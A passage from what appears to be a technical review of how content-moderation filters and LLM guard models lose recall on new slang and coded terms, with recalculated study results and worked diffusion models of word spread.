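| 2020–2022 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 2016–2019 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 2013–2015 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

About 14 of the 32 points lost in the first column are due to distance in time. The control also lost 18 points over the same years, and GPT-5 lost 19, so the early tweets were harder to classify. Measured from the start of the training data, the differences from the control for both of the older groups are roughly 2.5 points of recall per year.

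The loss of 2.5 points a year is the closest these studies come to a decay rate, but it has several problems. The false positive rate wasn't fixed. Each year's test set had only 200 tweets, and probably fewer than 40 of those from 2013 were hateful. The paper describes its scores as macro averages, but the recall column seems to cover hateful tweets alone, because only that reading fits the paper's breakdown of which hateful tweets the model missed. The figure also comes from testing on tweets older than the training data. Justen and colleagues found that filters lost much less when tested on older comments than on newer ones, so a filter used on newer text might lose more than 2.5 points a year.

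### Language models that are newer than the posts

Most filters in those tests learned from a dated set of labels. A prompted language model has no such set, and its general training data may be more recent than the posts it judges. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models of several kinds, including GPT-4o, Perspective API and some small open models. In the first experiment, the models labelled 3,000 Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, written between 2017 and 2022, as "respectful" or "toxic".

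F1 on hateful posts fell for most models. GPT-4o, the best model overall, went from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones. Their example is "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult.

Ordinary staleness can't explain this. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, after the last post, and every cut-off date the paper lists is September 2021 or later. If distance from the cut-off were the problem, the 2017 posts should have been the hardest, but they had the highest F1.

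Prevalence explains the pattern better. The paper doesn't report how many posts were hateful each year, but its scores give this away. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of exactly zero on hateful posts every year, so it apparently labelled everything as harmless. For such a model, F1 on harmless posts depends only on the share $p$ of posts that are harmless:

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from 50% to 29%.

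The other models' error rates then follow from their two published F1 scores, $F_h$ for hateful posts and $F_n$ for harmless ones. Let $E$ be the share of all posts that the model gets wrong. The shares that it correctly flags and correctly lets through are

$$TP = \frac{E\,F_h}{2(1-F_h)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad TN = \frac{E\,F_n}{2(1-F_n)}.$$

Since $TP + TN + E = 1$, we can solve for $E$. Recall is $TP/(1-p)$, and the false positive rate is $1 - TN/p$. The recall and false positive rates below were recalculated this way.

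| Model | Hateful F1, 2017 → 2022 | Implied recall, 2017 → 2022 | Implied false positive rate, 2017 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.31 → 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 → 0.53 | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.44 → 0.44 |
| Perspective API | 0.49 → 0.44 | 0.35 → 0.34 | 0.08 → 0.08 |

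GPT-4o caught about the same share of hateful posts in 2017 and 2022. With its 2017 error rates and the 2022 prevalence of hateful posts, its F1 would have been 0.63, so the change in prevalence accounts for about four fifths of the fall in F1. The rest comes from more false positives. Di Bonaventura and colleagues illustrate the decline with mT0-large, an open multilingual model, but its error rates hardly changed. FLAN-T5-xl, however, may really have got worse.

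These figures can't rule out a rise or fall of about 10 points in GPT-4o's recall, because the samples appear to be small. Several models' scores are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts in 2017, about 60 of them hateful, and about 720 posts in 2022. In the years between, GPT-4o's implied recall ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 with no trend.

The second experiment tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that were identical except that the second sentence replaced a known word with a neologism. The neologisms date from 2020 to 2023. Some are new expressions for new things ("long covid"), some are built from existing words ("doomscrolling"), and some are old words with new senses ("ice" for cars that burn fuel). Replacing the word shouldn't change the verdict, because the meaning stays the same. The label-flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes.

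Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large had the highest rate, 16%. The rate was 15% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 9% for GPT-4o and 3% for Perspective. Four models never changed a label, but three of them gave every sentence the same one, and the fourth rarely gave a usable answer. Neologisms built from existing words caused slightly more label changes on average (6.5%) than old words with new senses (5.3%).

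A flip can go in either direction and can happen on a harmless sentence, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed a harmful text. Almost all of these sentences were harmless. OpenAI's moderation service gave all 341 the same label, and its macro F1 of 0.484 implies that only about 21 were hateful. GPT-4o changed its verdict on about 32 pairs, so at least 11 of those changes, and probably most of them, involved harmless sentences. The experiment shows that an unfamiliar word can change a model's verdict. It provides very little evidence about recall, both because so few of the sentences were hateful and because words like "doomscrolling" aren't coded terms.

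Flips also do not become more common as the words get newer. GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data end in September 2021, changed its verdict on 12% of pairs with neologisms from 2020, 22% of those from 2021 and 12% of those from 2022. About eight pairs date from 2023, too few to be informative.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether static benchmarks, which ignore dates, predict how well models handle changing language. They ranked the models on four such benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from their own experiments. They report correlations between −0.28 and −0.15 for the Reddit posts, and between −0.31 and 0.19 for the neologisms. They conclude that static benchmarks are an unreliable guide. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the negative correlations could be due to chance.

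But the coefficients don't match the scores printed in the same paper. Ranking the 20 models by those scores and applying the standard formula gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 for the Reddit posts and, using macro F1, 0.57 to 0.68 for the neologism sentences. The mismatch also affects benchmarks unrelated to time. The paper reports a correlation of 0.39 between HateCheck and Dynabench, but its scores give 0.93. The paper probably contains a calculation error. Models that do well on undated benchmarks generally did well on the Reddit posts and neologism sentences too, though four RoBERTa filters trained on Dynabench's adversarial examples ranked lower on the Reddit posts than on most of the benchmarks. A ranking also can't show decay, because it would stay the same if every filter lost 20 points of recall.

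### Recall on new terms and new harms

A filter can miss many harmful texts that contain new terms and still have high overall recall if such texts are rare. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only at these texts. They compiled 974 Chinese expressions that look innocent but have acquired a harmful meaning, such as "Android", which has become a label for people seen as poor or tasteless. They included a term only if the first page of search results showed the harmful meaning, so the list would exclude terms known only to a small group.

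The study tested filters on 490 harmful sentences and 134 harmless ones containing neologisms. Among commercial moderation services, Baidu's caught none of the harmful sentences, Perspective caught 6%, and the best of three services from Tencent and Alibaba caught 26%. Prompted language models caught far more: 56% for GPT-4o, 62% for Qwen2.5-7B, 77% for Qwen3-8B, 86% for Qwen3-Max and 92% for Gemini 3 Flash. The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max flagged almost none of the harmless sentences and that Gemini flagged about 3%, so looser thresholds don't explain these differences.

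Real posts might give lower figures. Qwen3-Max helped select the terms and wrote the example sentences, which probably favours it. Many of the expressions are also several years old, so some models' training data would have included them. Still, the study directly measures how often a filter catches a text whose harm depends on an unfamiliar term, and a forecast based on the spread of words has to include that rate.

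The closest thing to a time-ordered test of a current guard model comes from the technology company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that went into production on March 30, 2026. Over the next three months, the company collected kinds of harmful request that the guard was letting through, including requests for help with gambling. On a test set drawn mainly from real traffic, the guard's recall for the gambling category was 0.43, with a false positive rate of 0.18. After retraining, recall was 0.99 and the false positive rate was 0.015. For two other new categories, the paper gives only the original guard's F1, which was 0.22 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty and 0.61 for misinformation about physical harm.

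Ming and colleagues chose these categories because the guard was failing on them, and it may have failed just as badly on the day of its release, so the result does not show that the guard lost half its recall in three months. People asked for help with gambling long before March 2026, and the guard had never learned to treat such requests as harmful. Other companies' guards had F1 scores from 0.07 to 0.84 on the same gambling texts, so the coverage of a guard's training evidently matters a great deal, whatever its date.

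### The results side by side

The table includes the two shorter studies from the previous section. Where a figure is a recalculation or an estimate, it says so.

| Study | Texts | Time between training and test | Result | Does it measure recall on harmful texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florio and colleagues | Italian tweets | 9 to 14 months | Recall rose from 0.54 to 0.71, false positive rate from 0.17 to 0.24 (recalculated) | Yes, but with a changing false positive rate |
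| Justen and colleagues | German newspaper comments | Up to 8 months | Average recall over both classes fell from 0.66 to 0.61 | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Five collections in four languages | Varies within collections spanning 10 days to 8 years | Between a 44-point loss and an 11-point gain; at equal false positive rates, between a 22-point loss and a 12-point gain (estimated) | Yes, but with a changing false positive rate |
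| Ushio and Camacho-Collados | English tweets, partly the same as those of Jin and colleagues | Up to 11 days after the last training tweet | Recent training tweets raised accuracy by 5.2%, or 3.1% with an equal class mix | No |
| Bokaei and colleagues | Persian tweets | 4 to 7 years, backwards | Recall 14 points below the control | Apparently, but with a changing false positive rate |
| Di Bonaventura and colleagues | Reddit posts | Mostly none, as most posts predate the known training cut-offs | GPT-4o's hateful F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60; recall stayed at 0.81 (recalculated) | No, only by recalculation |
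| Cui and colleagues | Chinese sentences with neologisms | Not controlled | Recall of 0.56 to 0.92 for prompted language models, 0 to 0.26 for moderation services | Yes, but only for texts with such terms |
| Ming and colleagues | Requests to chatbots | Up to 3 months after release | Recall of 0.43 on one new category | Yes, but only for a category chosen because the guard missed it |

### Why some filters decay faster than others

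Jin and colleagues concluded that the loss grows with the time span of the data. Their own datasets don't fit that conclusion well when compared at equal false positive rates. Eight years of Chinese posts show almost no loss, while ten days of English tweets show a loss of about 8 points. Few new words can spread in ten days, so the loss on the English tweets probably reflects what people happened to be talking about at the time.

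Events and the people involved in them explain more. The Chinese collection contains comments found with general search terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and its later posts cover much the same topics as its earlier ones. In the English collection with the large loss, much of the later abuse stems from a single show. The pandemic had a similar effect on the German newspaper comments. Among the five Twitter tasks, performance fell on those that depended on knowing who or what a tweet was about. A reader can usually tell whether a tweet is happy or angry without recognising the names in it.

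Operators should therefore expect faster decay where the targets of abuse keep changing, as in politics, which accounts for 76% of the hateful tweets in the Persian data. The decay researchers find also depends on how they collect posts. A dataset gathered with the hashtag of a current show will contain a sudden wave of abuse about that show. Most operators' traffic is more varied, so their filters would probably lose less recall.

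The type of model makes some difference. On the English tweets about sexism and racism, plain RoBERTa lost 16.9 points of macro F1 in the time-ordered split, while a version already trained on 11 hate speech datasets lost 12.9. Prompted models have no labelled training set to go out of date, but their results still vary from year to year. GPT-5's recall on the Persian tweets ranged from 0.50 to 0.88.

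Studies seem to disagree on whether newer general training data helps a filter keep up with language change. Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that pre-training on text from the test period didn't protect a fine-tuned filter. On hate speech, all ten models had seen text from that period in pre-training but still did worse without recent labels. In the Chinese study, newer models did much better. Qwen3-8B caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful neologisms than Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model of the previous generation. General skill at spotting abuse doesn't explain this gap, because both models were 93% accurate on abusive and harmless sentences without neologisms.

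The two findings are compatible if the two kinds of filter use their general training differently. A fine-tuned filter learns what to flag from its labelled examples, and general training text about a television contestant doesn't teach it that tweets about her tend to be abusive. A prompted model already has a description of abuse but needs the meaning of the word. Qwen2.5-7B's training data end in October 2023. It made up a meaning for "spring mountain philosophy", a phrase from February 2024 that mocks people who scheme against their own group, and classified the sentence as safe. The amount of training text in the language of the posts probably matters too, since GPT-4o caught fewer of the Chinese neologisms than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from a Chinese developer.

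## Modelling how a new word spreads

To forecast how much recall a filter will lose to a new word, an operator needs to know whether the word will catch on, how far it will spread and how fast. The two standard equations for how words spread, the logistic curve and the Bass model, can fit a word's complete history well, but data from its first few months are usually compatible with very different outcomes. Most studies of online slang predict only which words will succeed. None of the studies below forecast how far or how fast a real word would spread and then checked the forecast against later data.

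These studies cover ordinary slang and other new words. People who use coded terms often want to hide their meaning from moderators, so those terms may spread differently.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

Let $y(t)$ be the number of people in a community who use a word in month $t$. Suppose that people pick up the word only by copying others, and that at most $K$ people will ever use it. The word then spreads slowly at first, because there are few people to copy, and slowly again at the end, because few people are left to copy them:

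$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right), \qquad y(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_m)}}.$$

The equation on the right is the logistic curve. It has the familiar S-shape and three parameters:

- $K$ is the ceiling, the number of users at which the word levels off.
- $r$ is the growth rate. While the word is rare, its users multiply by $e^r$ each month. With $r = 0.5$, they grow by 65% a month and double about every six weeks.
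- $t_m$ is the midpoint, the month in which the word reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest.

A logistic word can't start from nothing, since somebody has to use it before anyone can copy it. The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe the adoption of new products, adds influence from outside the community:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \left(a + b\,\frac{y}{K}\right)(K-y).$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which people who don't yet use the word adopt it because of something outside, such as a news report or a film. The other rate, $b$, measures imitation within the community. If the word starts with no users, the solution is

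$$y(t) = K\,\frac{1-e^{-(a+b)t}}{1+\frac{b}{a}\,e^{-(a+b)t}}.$$

The Bass model becomes the logistic curve when there is no outside influence ($a = 0$) but the word has a few initial users. If there is no imitation ($b = 0$), adoption is fastest on the first day and then slows.

The balance between $a$ and $b$ determines how much warning an operator gets. When $b$ is larger than $a$, growth peaks at $t = \ln(b/a)/(a+b)$. If $b$ is 0.5, the peak comes after about 7.7 months when $a$ is 0.01 and about 2.7 months when $a$ is 0.1.

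Neither curve ever falls, although slang often goes out of fashion. A forecaster who uses either one has to model the decline separately or accept that the forecast will eventually be too high.

### Fitting a curve to six months of counts

Suppose 10,000 people post in a community each month and the following numbers of them use a new word. The figures are invented.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
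|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the word | 10 | 16 | 27 | 43 | 69 | 110 |

One can fit a logistic curve to these counts by hand. Choose a ceiling $K$ and rearrange the equation:

$$\ln\frac{y}{K-y} = r(t-t_m).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $t$, so we can calculate the left-hand side for each month and fit a straight line to the results. With a ceiling of 1,000, the values rise from $\ln(10/990) = -4.60$ in month 0 to $\ln(110/890) = -2.09$ in month 5, so the slope $r$ is about 0.50 a month. The line crosses zero at the midpoint, about month 9.2. The table shows the same calculation for a much lower ceiling and for one that includes the whole community.

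| Assumed ceiling | $r$ | Midpoint (month) | Fitted users, months 0–5 | Forecast, month 6 | Forecast, month 8 | Forecast, month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 10, 16, 27, 44, 70, 107 | 154 | 258 | 376 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 9.2 | 10, 16, 27, 43, 69, 110 | 169 | 357 | 805 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 14.3 | 10, 16, 26, 43, 69, 111 | 179 | 457 | 2,487 |

All three curves fit every count to within about three users, while chance alone could move the last count by about 20 either way. Yet their forecasts for month 12 range from 376 to 2,487 users. Another month of data would hardly help to distinguish the curves, because their forecasts for month 6 differ by about as much as the count could vary by chance. The curves are far enough apart to distinguish by month 8, but if the lowest ceiling is correct, the word will already have passed the midpoint of its growth by then.

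The problem isn't peculiar to the logistic curve. Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026), in *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, analysed a model in which people can also stop using a word. In its simplest form, with one community and no outside influence, the share $\pi$ of people who use the word follows

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \beta\pi(1-\pi) - \mu\pi = (\beta-\mu)\pi - \beta\pi^2,$$

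where $\beta$ is the rate of adoption and $\mu$ the rate of abandonment. While $\pi$ is small, $\pi^2$ is negligible, so the early counts depend only on the difference $\beta - \mu$. The ceiling, however, is $1 - \mu/\beta$. A word with rates of 0.5 and 0 will reach everybody, one with rates of 1 and 0.5 will reach half the community, and one with rates of 5 and 4.5 will reach a tenth of it. All three grow at the same rate at first.

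Area and colleagues proved a version of this result for several connected communities. They also simulated 120 datasets with known adoption and abandonment rates, each covering eight communities over 60 periods, and estimated those rates from the counts. The typical error was 17% for the adoption rate but 68% for the abandonment rate, so even a fairly long series can leave the ceiling uncertain.

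### What a finished curve reveals about its causes

Once a word has finished spreading, the shape of its curve can help show why it spread. *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues, 2014) used yearly counts from Google's scanned books to study cases in which one spelling or verb form replaced another. It measured the new form's share of all uses, so the curve's ceiling could be fixed at 100%.

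The Bass model gave very different results for the three main examples. For the German reform of 1996, which replaced "ß" with "ss" in many words, it gave $a = 0.229$ and $b = 0$ per year. So about a fifth of the remaining old spellings disappeared each year, with no sign of imitation, which makes sense because official bodies imposed the reform. For Russian names in English, where endings like "-ov" replaced "-off" and "-ow", the model gave $a = 0$ and $b = 0.099$, which suggests that writers copied one another. "Spilled" replaced "spilt" much more slowly, with $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.030$.

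Comparing $a$ with $b$ doesn't directly tell us how many people adopted the new form because of outside influence. When a share $\rho$ has already adopted it, outside influence accounts for $a/(a+b\rho)$ of new adoptions. Averaging over the whole process gives the overall outside share:

$$G = \int_0^1 \frac{a}{a+b\rho}\,d\rho = \frac{a}{b}\ln\frac{a+b}{a}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $G$ is 0.69 rather than 0.5, because imitation is weak while there are few people to imitate. For "spilled", the rounded parameters imply that outside influence caused about a tenth of the change.

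Ghanbarnejad and colleagues tested three ways of estimating this share. The first checks only whether a purely external or a purely imitative curve fits better. In a simulation where the true outside share was 40%, it strongly but wrongly favoured the external curve. Fitting the full Bass model gave 42%, and measuring the adoption rate directly from the slope of the curve gave 40%, but the slope method was too sensitive to noise to be much use on real yearly counts. The Bass fit gave the most precise results on real data, though it was still inconclusive in some cases. Imitation seemed to dominate for most of the ten English verbs they studied, but not for "wake".

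They conclude that S-curves are not universal. Rescaling the axes can't turn the German spelling curve into the curve for Russian names, because one starts abruptly and the other slowly. An operator therefore can't assume that the next word will follow the curve of a past one. Words driven by outside events are especially hard to forecast because they may have no slow early phase, as with "corona" in the German newspaper comments.

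New slang is also harder to model than a spelling change, because its maximum frequency is unknown and it may not replace any particular older word. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues write that quantitative descriptions of S-curves can predict future developments, but they fitted curves to changes that were finished or nearly finished and did not test a forecast against data from later years.

### Dissemination across people and phrases

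Two words can be equally frequent even if one is used across a whole community and the other by only a handful of enthusiasts. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2010), in *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups*, asked whether this difference predicts what later happens to a word. They studied two groups, one about the Linux operating system and one about hip-hop, on Usenet, a network of discussion forums older than the web.

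Their measure, user dissemination, compares the number of people who used a word, $U$, with the number one would expect if everybody drew words at random from the same pool:

$$D^U = \frac{U}{\tilde U}, \qquad \tilde U = \sum_i \left(1-e^{-f m_i}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the word's share of all the words in the group, and $m_i$ is the number of words that person $i$ wrote. The expression in brackets is the chance that this person would use the word at least once. A value below 1 means that fewer people use the word than expected from its frequency. In the Linux group around the start of 1998, "thanks" and "redhat", the name of a Linux company, each appeared about 4,100 times in half a year, but "thanks" had a dissemination of 1.19 and "redhat" 0.75. Altmann and colleagues calculated dissemination across discussion threads in the same way.

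Words with a user dissemination of about 0.4 tended to become rarer over the next two years, while those near 1 tended to hold steady or become more common. User dissemination explained 9.9% of the variance in frequency change in the Linux group and 22.0% in the hip-hop group. Thread dissemination explained 3.5% and 5.0%, and a word's initial frequency explained less than 0.5% in either group.

These figures leave most of the change unexplained, and they probably overstate the value of dissemination for forecasting. Altmann and colleagues found similar patterns when they ran the calculation backwards in time, which suggests that temporary bursts account for part of the relationship. If a few people use a word heavily for six months, its frequency is unusually high and its dissemination unusually low, so the word is probably rarer both before and after. The analysis also covers the entire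 vocabulary, most of which isn't new.

A word with low dissemination can still catch on. Altmann and colleagues compared rising slang such as "lol" with rising names of products and public figures, and found that the names tended to have lower dissemination. "Gnome", a desktop program released during the period, had a dissemination of only 0.46 while it was catching on, because its early users were bringing news of it to the group. An operator who sees a few people suddenly using a new term heavily should therefore check for an outside cause before dismissing the term. But the researchers chose these words because they had risen, so the comparison can't show how often words with low dissemination catch on.

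Stewart and Eisenstein (2018), in *Making "fetch" happen*, tested dissemination on 1.6 billion comments posted to Reddit between June 2013 and May 2016. They measured it across users, threads and subreddits (topic communities). They also introduced linguistic dissemination, which measures the variety of phrases a word appears in. For each month, they counted the distinct three-word sequences that contained the word. In "that's cool af haha", for example, "af" belongs to three sequences, counting the end of the sentence as a word. Frequent words appear in more sequences, so the researchers predicted the logarithm of this count from the logarithm of the word's frequency and used the difference between the actual and predicted values as the score. "Ish" and "aka" score high because they fit almost anywhere, while "yikes" and "yup" score low because they usually stand at the beginning or end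 of a sentence.

Stewart and Eisenstein compared 1,120 slang words that rose steadily over the three years, such as "tbh" (to be honest), with 530 that rose and then fell, such as "nparent" (narcissistic parent). Linguistic dissemination was the best of their measures for telling the groups apart. After adjustment for frequency and social dissemination, words in the lowest tenth for linguistic dissemination had less than a 40% chance of belonging to the rising group, compared with nearly 70% for words in the highest tenth. In the first three months, "kinda", which kept growing, had much higher linguistic dissemination relative to its frequency than "sorta", which declined.

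They also used each word's first three months of data to predict when it would start to decline. Each additional unit of linguistic dissemination was associated with a 28% lower risk of decline in any given month. Dissemination across users had no detectable effect.

Predicting how far the successful words would grow was much harder. Over one year, linguistic dissemination explained only 0.6% of the variance in their frequency change, and the three social measures together explained 0.7%. A word's starting frequency explained 10.8%, mainly because rare words tend to change most. Over two years, the figures were 1.3%, 1.0% and 21.4% respectively. Knowing who uses a growing word and in what phrases would therefore have barely improved a forecast of its frequency.

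Even predicting which words would succeed was easier than an operator's task. Stewart and Eisenstein used all 36 months to decide which words had risen steadily and which had risen and fallen, and they excluded words that did neither clearly. An operator looking at a new term in its third month can't know whether it will clearly follow either pattern. They tested their models on words left out of training, but those words came from the same three years. Words like "lmao" were already old in 2013, so their first months in the data were not their first months of use.

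### Social ties and network structure

A word's success may also depend on the social position of the people who use it. Del Tredici and Fernández (2018), in *The Road to Success*, followed 1,456 slang terms through 20 subreddits on subjects such as beer, running and Star Wars. Many terms appeared in several subreddits, which gave them 7,962 cases to study. They connected two users if they had commented close together in the same thread, and measured the strength of the tie by how many contacts the two shared:

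$$O_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{(k_i-1)+(k_j-1)-n_{ij}}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of contacts the two users share, and $k_i$ and $k_j$ are their total numbers of contacts. If each user has 11 contacts and they share five, the strength of their tie is 5 / (10 + 10 − 5), or one third. A user's own tie strength is the highest value among their ties, so a high score indicates that the user belongs to a close-knit group.

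The people who introduced new terms were usually well connected, but their ties were weak, typically with strengths between 0.1 and 0.3. Terms spread further when people in close-knit groups kept using them. In the Android subreddit, when someone with a tie strength of at least 0.5 had used a term in a single month, the term spread further over the next six months in 50% of cases, compared with 81% after six consecutive months of such use. For users with weak ties, the figure stayed at about 45% however long they used the term. But a term that people in close-knit groups use for six months in a row is probably already popular, and the comparison doesn't adjust for popularity.

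Del Tredici and Fernández then tried to predict success from the highest tie strength among a term's users in each month. They counted a term as successful if the share of members using it had grown by more than the community's average between its first six months and its last six. They counted terms whose share hadn't grown as failures and left out the cases in between. With three months of data, their classifier's F1 for successful terms was 0.62, against 0.58 for labels assigned at random in the right proportions. The F1 rose to 0.68 with six months of data and 0.76 with one or two years.

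F1 is a poor guide here too. About 55% of the terms were successful, so a classifier that labelled every term a success would have an F1 of about 0.71, higher than the result with six months of data. The comparison with random labels still suggests that tie strength helps predict success, but this may be partly because it reflects popularity, since the highest value among a thousand users will usually be higher than the highest among ten. As in Stewart and Eisenstein's experiment, the test terms came from the same period as the training terms.

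An operator also has to allow for words that nobody has used yet. Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change*, modelled how many slang terms appear in a community for the first time each month. They tracked about 80,000 terms from two online dictionaries in 4,420 subreddits up to October 2018. Always guessing the average gave an error of 19.4 terms a month. Their best model, which used only the structure of the user network, reduced this to 9.2.

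Communities gained more new terms when they were larger, had denser connections between members, and had contact with other influential communities. They gained fewer when they were divided into separate clusters. The model missed some surges after outside events such as a game release. Zhu and Jurgens split the months between training and test sets at random rather than in time order, so a forecast for next year would probably be less accurate than the test predictions.

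They also predicted how long new terms that survived for more than three months would last in a community. Their best model had a concordance of 0.718, which means it correctly predicted which of two terms would disappear first about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test communities were absent from the training data, so the pattern carries over from one community to another. But the researchers averaged the network's features over every month in which a term was in use, including months that would still be in the future when an operator made a forecast.

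Most terms stayed local. Between January 2008 and October 2018, the number found in only one subreddit grew from 1,992 to 23,397, while the number found in more than 60% of subreddits grew only from 7 to 22. A sensible ceiling for a new word's spread is therefore usually the size of one community rather than the whole platform.

Geography can limit a word's spread as well. In *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media*, Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) tracked 2,603 words through 107 million tweets from 200 American metropolitan areas. They estimated whether the use of words in one city helped predict their use in another a week later. Influence was most likely between cities with similar proportions of African American residents, and large cities tended to lead smaller ones. Using demographics, distance and population, they distinguished linked pairs of cities from unlinked ones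 with 74.4% accuracy, compared with 66.5% using distance and population alone and 50% by chance.

These results concern where words travel, but Eisenstein and colleagues' method of preparing counts is useful for any diffusion curve. They counted people rather than uses, because one person may use a word hundreds of times. They also adjusted for changes in the share of all tweets that Twitter made available, which seems to have varied between 5% and 15%. Without that adjustment, a word could appear to spread when only the sample had grown. However, their model factors out each word's overall popularity, which is what an operator would want to forecast.

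### Predicting how far and how fast

*From sunblock to softblock* (2026) studies why new words appear. It divides earlier research into three groups, on predicting whether words will emerge, persist or decline. None of the three covers predicting how many people will use a word.

*From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) is the closest attempt to model speed. It followed 3,965 slang terms in 54 subreddits whose moderators kept glossaries. Slang is difficult to count because it often reuses ordinary words. In a subreddit about the novels behind *Game of Thrones*, for example, "book!" before a name means the character as written in the books. Wang and colleagues used a small language model, Gemma-4-E4B, to judge whether each use had the glossary meaning. Its precision and recall were both 93% on human-labelled comments. An operator could use the same method to draw a diffusion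 curve for a coded term that also has an innocent sense, once someone has written down its coded meaning.

Wang and colleagues then modelled how many people would use a term for the first time in the following month. Terms gained more new users when their current users connected separate parts of the community, and fewer when those users had many direct contacts. But people with many contacts adopted terms sooner after first encountering them.

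Terms also gained fewer new users when they appeared in more varied contexts. This seems to contradict Stewart and Eisenstein, who found that words used in a greater variety of phrases were more likely to grow. But Stewart and Eisenstein compared different words and measured variety by counting phrases. Wang and colleagues compared the same word in different months and measured variety by comparing the meanings of whole comments. They suggest that varied use makes a term harder to learn at first, and the effect of varied meanings faded when they looked further ahead.

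Their model can't forecast in its present form. It includes a separate adjustment for each subreddit in each month, which absorbs the effects of events such as a new game and can't be known until the month is over. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each factor is associated with new users, but not how accurately the model predicts their number in later months. Moderators mostly add a term to a glossary after it has caught on, so the data contain few terms that failed to spread.

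Area and colleagues tested a forecast on later periods, but only with simulated data. They fitted their model to 30 periods and predicted whether each community would record the word at least once in each of the next 30. These predictions had a 24% lower squared error than a constant probability. When the simulated data broke some of the model's assumptions, the improvement fell to 13%. Predicting whether a word will appear at all is also much easier than predicting how many people will use it.

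Area and colleagues tested their models of spread on real data, taking 144 words from Spanish-language newspapers and predicting each word's use in one country from its use in the others. A baseline that assumed a constant rate of use beat the models for 84% to 94% of the words. Newspapers may pick up words differently from online communities, and the test held out countries rather than later years, so the result doesn't show that diffusion models fail for slang. Even so, an operator should compare any diffusion forecast with a very simple one before relying on it.

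| Study | What it predicts or explains | Was the test on future data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghanbarnejad and colleagues | How fast one form replaces another, and why | No, they fitted past changes |
| Altmann and colleagues | Which words gain or lose frequency over two years, and by how much | No, they measured later changes but held out no data |
| Stewart and Eisenstein | Which words keep growing, when others decline, and how much growing words change | No, they held out words from the same period |
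| Del Tredici and Fernández | Which words succeed | No, they held out words from the same period |
| Zhu and Jurgens | How many new words appear, and how long they last | No, they held out random months or whole communities |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Where words travel | No, they held out pairs of cities |
| Wang and colleagues | How fast a word gains new users | No, they report associations only |
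| Area and colleagues | Whether and how often a word appears | Only in simulations |

If the operator can't estimate a word's ceiling from early counts, the best available guide is probably how far earlier words spread on the same platform. Del Tredici and Fernández found that a few terms spread widely in each community while most barely spread at all, so high ceilings should be rare.

Suppose that an operator looks up past terms that, like the invented word above, reached about 110 users by month 5. It finds that 80% of them levelled off near 400 users, 18% near 1,000 and 2% near 10,000. The six monthly counts fit all three ceilings about equally well, so they give no reason to change these percentages. The average forecast for month 12 is then

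$$0.80 \times 376 + 0.18 \times 805 + 0.02 \times 2{,}487 \approx 495 \text{ users}.$$

The most likely outcome is about 376 users, but there is a 2% chance of about 2,500. If the highest ceiling had a 10% chance instead, and the chance of the lowest fell by 8 percentage points, the average would rise to about 660. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how often past terms with a similar start became very popular, which an operator would have to work out from its own records.

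## How coded terms differ from ordinary slang

To forecast a word's spread, an operator must count its users in the first few months and compare it with earlier words. Coded terms make both harder. Many also have an innocent sense, so counts mix harmful uses with harmless ones, and operators tend to discover the terms late. Some terms become less useful once outsiders understand them. People may also drop a term because a filter catches it, so updating the filter changes the process the operator is trying to forecast. Researchers have some evidence of each problem, but none of the studies below followed a single term from the day a filter began catching it until another term replaced it.

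### Words that keep an innocent sense

In November 2026, Franzese and colleagues released HALTT, a lexicon of English words that gained a derogatory sense without losing their neutral one. They built it by filtering nine existing lists of abusive words in stages.

| Stage | Words left |
|---|---|
| Combine the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Keep singular forms of at least four letters that have a structured Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
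| Require a neutral and a derogatory sense, and moderate frequency in both old newspapers and modern posts | 2,503 |
| Have a small language model confirm both kinds of sense from the definitions, without seeing the word | 522 |
| Have two Gemini 3 models judge each word by early 20th-century and by modern standards, and keep those that both models found to have changed | 23 |
| Check by hand | 19 |

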